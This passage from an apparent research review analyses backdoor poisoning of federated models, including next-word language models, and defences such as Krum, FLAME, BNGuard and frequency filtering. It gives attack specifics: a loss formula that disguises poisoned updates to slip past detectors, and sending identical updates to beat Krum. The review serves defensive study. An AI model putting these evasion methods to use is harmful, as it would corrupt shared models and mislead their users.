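The attacker kept its update close to the global model but did not adapt to FAROS, for example by matching the direction of honest updates. Hu and colleagues also do not report a test in which honest clients held the rare inputs. The scaling might move such clients' updates further from the ordinary ones. In the earlier example, if we square the entries of client D's update, keeping their signs and leaving out the normalisation, (2, 4) becomes (4, 16), and its angle from the ordinary updates rises from 63 to 76 degrees. The attacker's (2, −2) becomes (4, −4) and stays at 45 degrees. FAROS also keeps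 a fixed number of clients, so it rejects some honest ones even when nobody is attacking.

### Filtering updates without judging clients

Huang and Yang (2026) designed the method in *TASER* for swarms of drones that train a model together without a server, each exchanging data only with its neighbours. The method does not try to determine which drones are honest.

Each drone writes its update as one long list of numbers and converts it into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform. Low frequencies describe slow changes along the list, and high frequencies describe rapid ones. The drone scores each frequency by how strong it is in the drone's own training batches and how consistently those batches push it in the same direction. It keeps the top 10 to 20 per cent, asks its neighbours for their values at those frequencies only, and converts the combined result back into an update. The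 method relies on a backdoor lying mostly in frequencies that the main task does not need.

Huang and Yang tested the frequency filter with 200 clients, a fifth of them malicious. Backdoor accuracy stayed below 20 per cent on CIFAR-10 and on handwriting data, against both an edge-case attack and one that aligns its updates with honest ones. Main accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on handwriting. Neither attack was adapted to evade the filter. Huang and Yang also describe the attackers' data as carrying a fixed trigger pattern, so it is unclear whether the edge-case test used unaltered pictures.

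The method rejects no client, but it may still discard what clients with unusual data have learned. Each drone requests the frequencies that matter for its own pictures. If none of those pictures show a rare plane, nothing leads the drone to request the frequencies that encode the plane, whether a neighbour labelled it correctly or not. Huang and Yang report no test with honest clients that hold the rare inputs. The method in its current form is also incompatible with secure aggregation, because neighbours read parts of one another's updates.

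### Inputs from outside the distribution

Xu and colleagues tested the out-of-distribution targets that Wang and colleagues had excluded. They made a CIFAR-10 photo classifier give a chosen label to handwritten digits. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and each replaced 30 per cent of its pictures with digits.

Against the plain form of the attack, Multi-Krum let through only 5.5 per cent of the malicious updates and FLAME 4.5 per cent. The researchers then disguised it. Each attacker first trains an honest model, $w_{\text{ref}}$, on its own clean data, and then trains on the poisoned data with penalties for straying from that model in distance or direction:

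$$\text{poisoned-data loss} + 0.1\,\|w - w_{\text{ref}}\|^2 + 100\,\big(1 - \cos(w, w_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The attacker needs time for a second round of training but doesn't need to know other clients' updates. Multi-Krum now accepted 60.5 per cent of the malicious updates and FLAME accepted 63.25 per cent, and backdoor accuracy was above 99 per cent under both. RFA limited backdoor accuracy to 66.9 per cent, but it failed completely when nine of the 20 clients were malicious.

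Xu and colleagues also proposed BNGuard, a defence against their own attack. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep a running mean and variance of the signals passing through them. Training on digits shifts these values in the first such layer, even if the attacker disguises the weights. The server summarises the values in four numbers per client, sorts the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger one. With BNGuard, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 7.8 per cent across three degrees of difference between clients' data.

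Another test, with 100 clients and 20 per round, shows how much a detector's success can depend on honest clients being alike. The figures show the share of malicious updates that each defence accepted.

| Defence | Clients with similar data | Clients with differing data |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 1.86% | 44.47% |
| FLAME | 1.23% | 64.81% |
| BNGuard | 0.56% | 3.47% |

BNGuard kept working when clients differed, but it would probably do worse against edge-case backdoors. White digits on black backgrounds look nothing like photographs, whereas Southwest planes are photographs of a familiar kind. More importantly, the first layer's statistics depend mainly on the pictures and hardly at all on the labels. An honest client with correctly labelled Southwest planes and an attacker with the same planes labelled "truck" should therefore look almost identical to BNGuard. For digits this does little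 harm, because honest clients have no reason to train a photo classifier on them. (BNGuard could not have protected the CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues attacked, because they had removed its batch-normalisation layers.)

### Attackers who know the detector

The disguised digit attack works even if the attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses. Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows far more, including the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round. They chose these worst-case assumptions because a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

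Against Krum, the attacker starts with the update it wants to send and moves it towards the average honest update until it is just close enough for Krum to select. An attacker that controls several clients sends the same update from all of them, so the distance between those updates is zero and their Krum scores fall. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client among 20 was enough to beat Krum, with a backdoor accuracy of 97 per cent. Two were enough to beat FLAME, with a backdoor accuracy of 56 per cent. Four were needed to beat Multi-Metrics, a 2023 detector that combines three measures of distance and keeps the 30 per cent of clients with the best scores.

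Fenaux and colleagues then added a second step to each detector, in which the server retrains the aggregated model on 2,000 clean pictures. The detector forces the attacker to make small changes, and the retraining is meant to remove them. With eight malicious clients among 20, backdoor accuracy was 14 per cent with FLAME, 27 with Krum and 36 with Multi-Metrics. The researchers count any backdoor accuracy below 50 per cent as a success for the defence, so they call these combinations undefeated.

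Their comparison with earlier attacks covers patches and similar triggers, not rare inputs, and the retraining step may be weaker against an edge-case backdoor. Clean pictures from CIFAR-10 include no Southwest planes, so they can correct the false label only indirectly, by changing weights that the model uses for both. In the two-weight example used to explain Theorem 1, ordinary data do not involve the weight that holds the backdoor, so retraining on them would leave it unchanged.

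## How much access the attack needs in practice

An edge-case attack works only if the attacker takes part in training often enough to build up the backdoor and few or no honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the target inputs. Researchers usually assume both conditions. The first is very hard to meet on a phone keyboard with hundreds of millions of users, but an attacker might meet both in a federation of a few hospitals.

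### How often the attacker takes part

Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's participation in two ways. In one set of tests, the attacker joined at fixed intervals, from every round to one round in a hundred. In the other, the server picked clients at random, and attackers made up 0.5 to 5 per cent of them. The backdoor took longer to build up when the attacker joined less often, but even an attacker who rarely joined succeeded if training ran long enough. Wang and colleagues do not say how many rounds that took.

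These attackers still take part far more often than a single phone would in a large network. One attacker every ten rounds, among ten clients per round, sends 1 per cent of all updates. If a network has a million devices and selects 1,000 each round, a single device takes part about once in 1,000 rounds, and the server then averages its update with 999 others. That device sends one update in a million, so an attacker would need 10,000 such devices to send 1 per cent.

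The number of clients in each round makes little difference to a repeated attack. If attackers control a share $f$ of all clients and no update can be longer than $B$, they can shift the model by at most $fB$ per round on average, however many clients the server picks. In experiments with untargeted attacks, Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that the number of clients per round had no effect on robustness.

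In *SoK*, a review of backdoors that several clients plant together, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) also conclude that exposure depends on the malicious updates that reach the server, not on the share of clients an attacker nominally controls. In one of their tests with patch triggers, a single attacker who sent four scaled updates came within 6.1 percentage points of four attackers who sent one each.

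In the digit experiment in *RoFL*, an attacker with 3.3 per cent of the updates took about 75 rounds to make the backdoor work half the time, with a total shift of at most 3.75 typical honest updates. The table shows how long attackers with other shares of the updates would need to produce the same shift if honest training undid none of it. The last column gives the largest shift they could reach if honest training undid 1 per cent of it each round.

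| Attacker's share of updates | Rounds needed if nothing is undone | Largest shift if 1% is undone per round (in typical updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (one of ten hospitals) | 25 | 15 |
| 3.3% (*RoFL*) | 75 | 5 |
| 1% | 250 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 0.015 |

If honest training undoes even 1 per cent per round, an attacker with 1 per cent of the updates never reaches 3.75. The true rate of loss therefore matters a great deal, but few experiments measure it. In experiments by Dao and colleagues, an edge-case backdoor on handwriting averaged about 92 per cent accuracy at the end of the attack and stayed above 50 per cent for another 198 rounds. If accuracy fell in proportion to the shift, honest training undid about 0.3 per cent per round, and an attacker would need roughly 0.75 per cent of all updates to succeed. This estimate is crude because it combines two experiments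 with different settings, but it is close to the 0.5 to 1 per cent that Wang and colleagues give.

### What that share would cost on phones

*RoFL* argues that few attackers could control enough clients for a persistent attack. It estimates that they would need more than 1 per cent of clients, which in a large system means hundreds of thousands of devices.

Getting into a single round is much easier. An attacker with one device among a million has a 63 per cent chance of being selected at least once in 1,000 rounds. A limit on update size stops single-round attacks, so it is most useful in systems where attackers are seldom selected again.

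Shejwalkar and colleagues put realistic shares lower still, at up to 0.1 per cent of clients for an attacker who only poisons data and up to 0.01 per cent for one who also controls the training software. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so these shares would be a million and 100,000 phones. At the $25 per phone they assume, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into each phone's operating system, avoid Android's checks for tampering and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone who could do all this might earn more from stealing passwords or advertising fraud.

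An attacker could instead infect other people's phones, for example through a popular app. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an insider at the app's maker could more plausibly compromise a large share of clients, but such an insider could probably tamper with the server too.

Their percentages come from earlier surveys and discussions with specialists, not from counts of compromised phones. They also assume that the provider can keep out fake clients. If one computer could pass for thousands of phones, the price per client would fall sharply.

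If the estimates are right, attackers on phones control far less than the threshold of roughly 0.75 per cent of updates. But the threshold is close to zero for targets that honest training leaves almost untouched, such as the rare word fragments that Yoo and Kwak used. For these targets, an attacker with 0.1 per cent of the updates mainly needs a few thousand rounds.

### Small federations

Banks and hospitals form much smaller federations. Shejwalkar and colleagues put them at two to 100 members, all of which take part in every round. In a federation of ten, one dishonest member supplies a tenth of every average, three times the share that was enough in the *RoFL* digit test. That member never has to wait for the server to select it, and it can check after each round how well the backdoor works.

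Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that model poisoning is unlikely because contracts bind these members and professionals maintain their software. That is a good reason to expect few members to send manipulated updates, but it is less reassuring about false labels. A dishonest employee, or an intruder who can edit the training records, could relabel a few hundred examples without touching the software. Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that members can inspect their data and remove sets far larger than average. But an edge-case attack can work with a small set, as the one on the Swedish digits did with 66 pictures.

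### Results on untargeted attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that data poisoning was completely ineffective in small federations, even with plain averaging. In large systems, they found plain averaging held up well at realistic shares of attackers. With 0.1 per cent of clients poisoning their data, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent on handwriting. With 0.01 per cent of clients sending manipulated updates, it fell to 82.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 73.4 per cent on handwriting. When the server used a robust rule, even attacks by 1 per cent of clients reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point in most settings.

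These figures do not transfer to edge-case backdoors, because the attacks were untargeted and the researchers measured success by the fall in overall accuracy. By that measure even the Southwest backdoor would count as a failure. Every honest update also counteracts an untargeted attack, because all honest clients hold the inputs the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

The estimate of how many clients an attacker can control does carry over, because a compromised phone costs the same whatever the attacker does with it. So does their advice to cap how much data each client can contribute.

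### Who else holds the target inputs

To test the second condition, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker all, half or a tenth of the target examples and gave the rest, correctly labelled, to some of the honest clients. In all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of the examples, though it was still fairly strong when they held half.

Wang and colleagues explain the decline by saying that honest training "erases" the backdoor. The correction is strongest when the backdoor works best. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "truck" when it sees a Southwest plane. A picture labelled "truck" pushes $p$ up in proportion to $1-p$, and one labelled "airplane" pushes it down in proportion to $p$. If training uses $a$ false examples for every $h$ correct ones, and all count equally, the two sides balance when $a(1-p) = hp$, which gives

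$$p = \frac{a}{a+h}$$

A rough calculation suggests why an even split still favoured the attacker, though it ignores much of what happens in a real network. It counts how often examples enter training rather than how many exist. In the CIFAR-10 task, an even split gives the attacker 392 of the 784 pictures. An attacker who joins every tenth round trains on all 392 once every ten rounds. The server picks ten of the 200 clients per round, so each honest client joins only about once every 20 rounds. In ten rounds, honest clients therefore train on about 196 of their 392 pictures. "Truck" is then the label on 392 of the 588 pictures used, or 67 per cent. If the attacker holds only a tenth of the pictures, the share falls to 18 per cent.

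The CIFAR-10 test moves pictures from the attacker to honest clients, so it changes both groups' data at once. With 78 pictures instead of 784, the attacker's backdoor would probably have been weaker even if honest clients had held none of the pictures.

The percentages mean something different in the next-word task, where Wang and colleagues gave honest clients the same openings about Athens with a favourable last word. In the settings they call 50 and 90 per cent honest, they spread 40,000 and 72,000 of these sentences among 80,000 clients. The attacker's data contained the unflattering sentence 100 times. With ten clients per round and an attack every tenth round, honest clients would have trained on about 50 or 90 favourable copies for every 100 unflattering ones. The attacker held a tiny fraction of all the sentences about Athens but supplied most of those used in training, because it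 held all its copies itself and took part regularly.

The two conditions are therefore linked. In a system with a billion phones, an attacker's share is small, and somebody almost certainly has correct examples of nearly anything people photograph or type. If one phone in 1,000 held correct examples of an input, one in 10,000 belonged to the attacker, and each held the same number of examples, the false label would have only a 9 per cent chance. In a federation of ten hospitals, a rare condition or an unusual scanner may occur at only one member. If that member is the attacker, no other member has the examples needed to correct the label.

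### Random selection and uneven clients

Most attack papers fix in advance how many attackers join each round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding this assumption can be when a server picks ten of 100 clients at random. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100. The chance that one particular client is picked in five consecutive rounds is one in 100,000. An edge-case attack is less sensitive to random selection because the backdoor fades slowly and the attacker's rounds do not have to be consecutive.

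Chen and colleagues built a test system, TFLlib, in which the server picks clients at random, whether or not they are malicious. They made 1 to 10 of the 100 clients malicious and had ten clients train in each round. They also divided the data unevenly, gave slower devices less training to do and let clients with poor connections drop out. The server used plain federated averaging with no robust defence. They reported the average backdoor accuracy over the last tenth of training and its variation, rather than the final score.

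Most attacks were less effective than under the usual idealised conditions, or gave erratic results. Adding attackers did not always help. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, an attack that splits a trigger among several clients reached high backdoor accuracy at one proportion of attackers. The model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same proportion, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks remained effective on photographs and text.

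Chen and colleagues tested the edge-case attack on Texas100, a set of 67,330 hospital discharge records from Texas. The model sorts patients into 100 groups using 6,170 yes-or-no features, such as diagnoses and causes of injury. The attack worked at every share of attackers they tested and lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly. The three other attacks they could run on this kind of data were far weaker. They present the results as curves, without exact figures.

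This result is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not define a rare patient record. They describe the attack in general terms, as targeting seemingly simple inputs that are unlikely to appear in the training or test data, and do not specify the target label or the share of poisoned data. The targeted record could be a real but unusual combination of diagnoses, or a combination that no patient has, which would be more like the random-noise images in the *RoFL* tests. Only an attack on the first kind of record would be an edge-case backdoor that could harm a patient.

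The conditions were also less strict than "in the wild" suggests. With 100 clients, there can be no fewer than one attacker, and the server picks that client about once in ten rounds. Over the 500 rounds of the Texas100 test, it takes part about 50 times and sends 1 per cent of all updates, the same share as the attacker who joined every tenth round in the 2020 experiments. That share is ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning on phones. The test models a medium-sized federation better than it models a keyboard with a billion users.

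### What deployed systems use

Chen and colleagues also compared 14 software platforms for federated learning, some meant for real deployments and others only for simulations. Only three offered an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients. These were platforms from IBM and Alibaba and an academic one called Flower, and all three included Krum. Twelve of the 14 supported differential privacy, which normally involves clipping, so a platform without a robust rule may still be able to limit the size of updates. The comparison did not cover which of these features users turn on.

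According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Google began clipping updates and adding noise for Gboard in 2020, when it trained a Spanish-language model for users in Spain. It did this to stop the model from memorising what individuals had typed.

In 2022 Google announced a formal privacy guarantee for the Spanish model, with $\varepsilon = 8.9$. It was the first announced for a production neural network trained directly on user data. Google later extended such guarantees to all of Gboard's neural next-word models.

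The guarantee itself is a weak defence against backdoors. If it covers everything that one device contributes, one attacker can multiply the probability of a faulty model by up to $e^{8.9}$, or about 7,300. A one in a million chance could become 0.7 per cent. With two attackers the factor is more than 50 million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The clipping and noise may still protect the model much better than the formula implies, as they did in the tests by Naseri and colleagues.

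Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe three further measures in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. They set the clipping limit during training from the lengths of the updates, much as *RoFL* does with the median. They restrict clients' participation, which should also make it harder for a malicious phone to take part repeatedly. They also combine the private training with secure aggregation.

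Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server cannot run detectors that compare them, and each phone has to clip its own update. An attacker who only types false sentences into an ordinary phone is still subject to this clipping, but one who has replaced the phone's software can skip it unless the server also requires a proof of the update's length.

Later work on Gboard still focuses on privacy. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes secure hardware that lets outsiders verify how Google's servers process data. This protects users from the server but does not stop a compromised phone from sending poisoned updates. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes using privacy-preserving synthetic data to improve Gboard's language models. This data could in principle include correct examples of rare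 inputs, which would help counteract a backdoor, but Google's stated aim is to improve the typing experience.

The evidence that edge-case backdoors work comes from simulated clients. Wang and colleagues ran theirs on rented Amazon servers. These simulations show what an attacker could do with a given amount of access, but not whether anyone has obtained it. Incident reports would be a poor guide to that too, because a planted error on an unusual input looks much like an ordinary error. For example, Wang and colleagues cite news reports of image classifiers that gave offensive labels to people from minorities with no attacker involved. An operator that used secure aggregation could not inspect individual updates to find out whether an error was planted.
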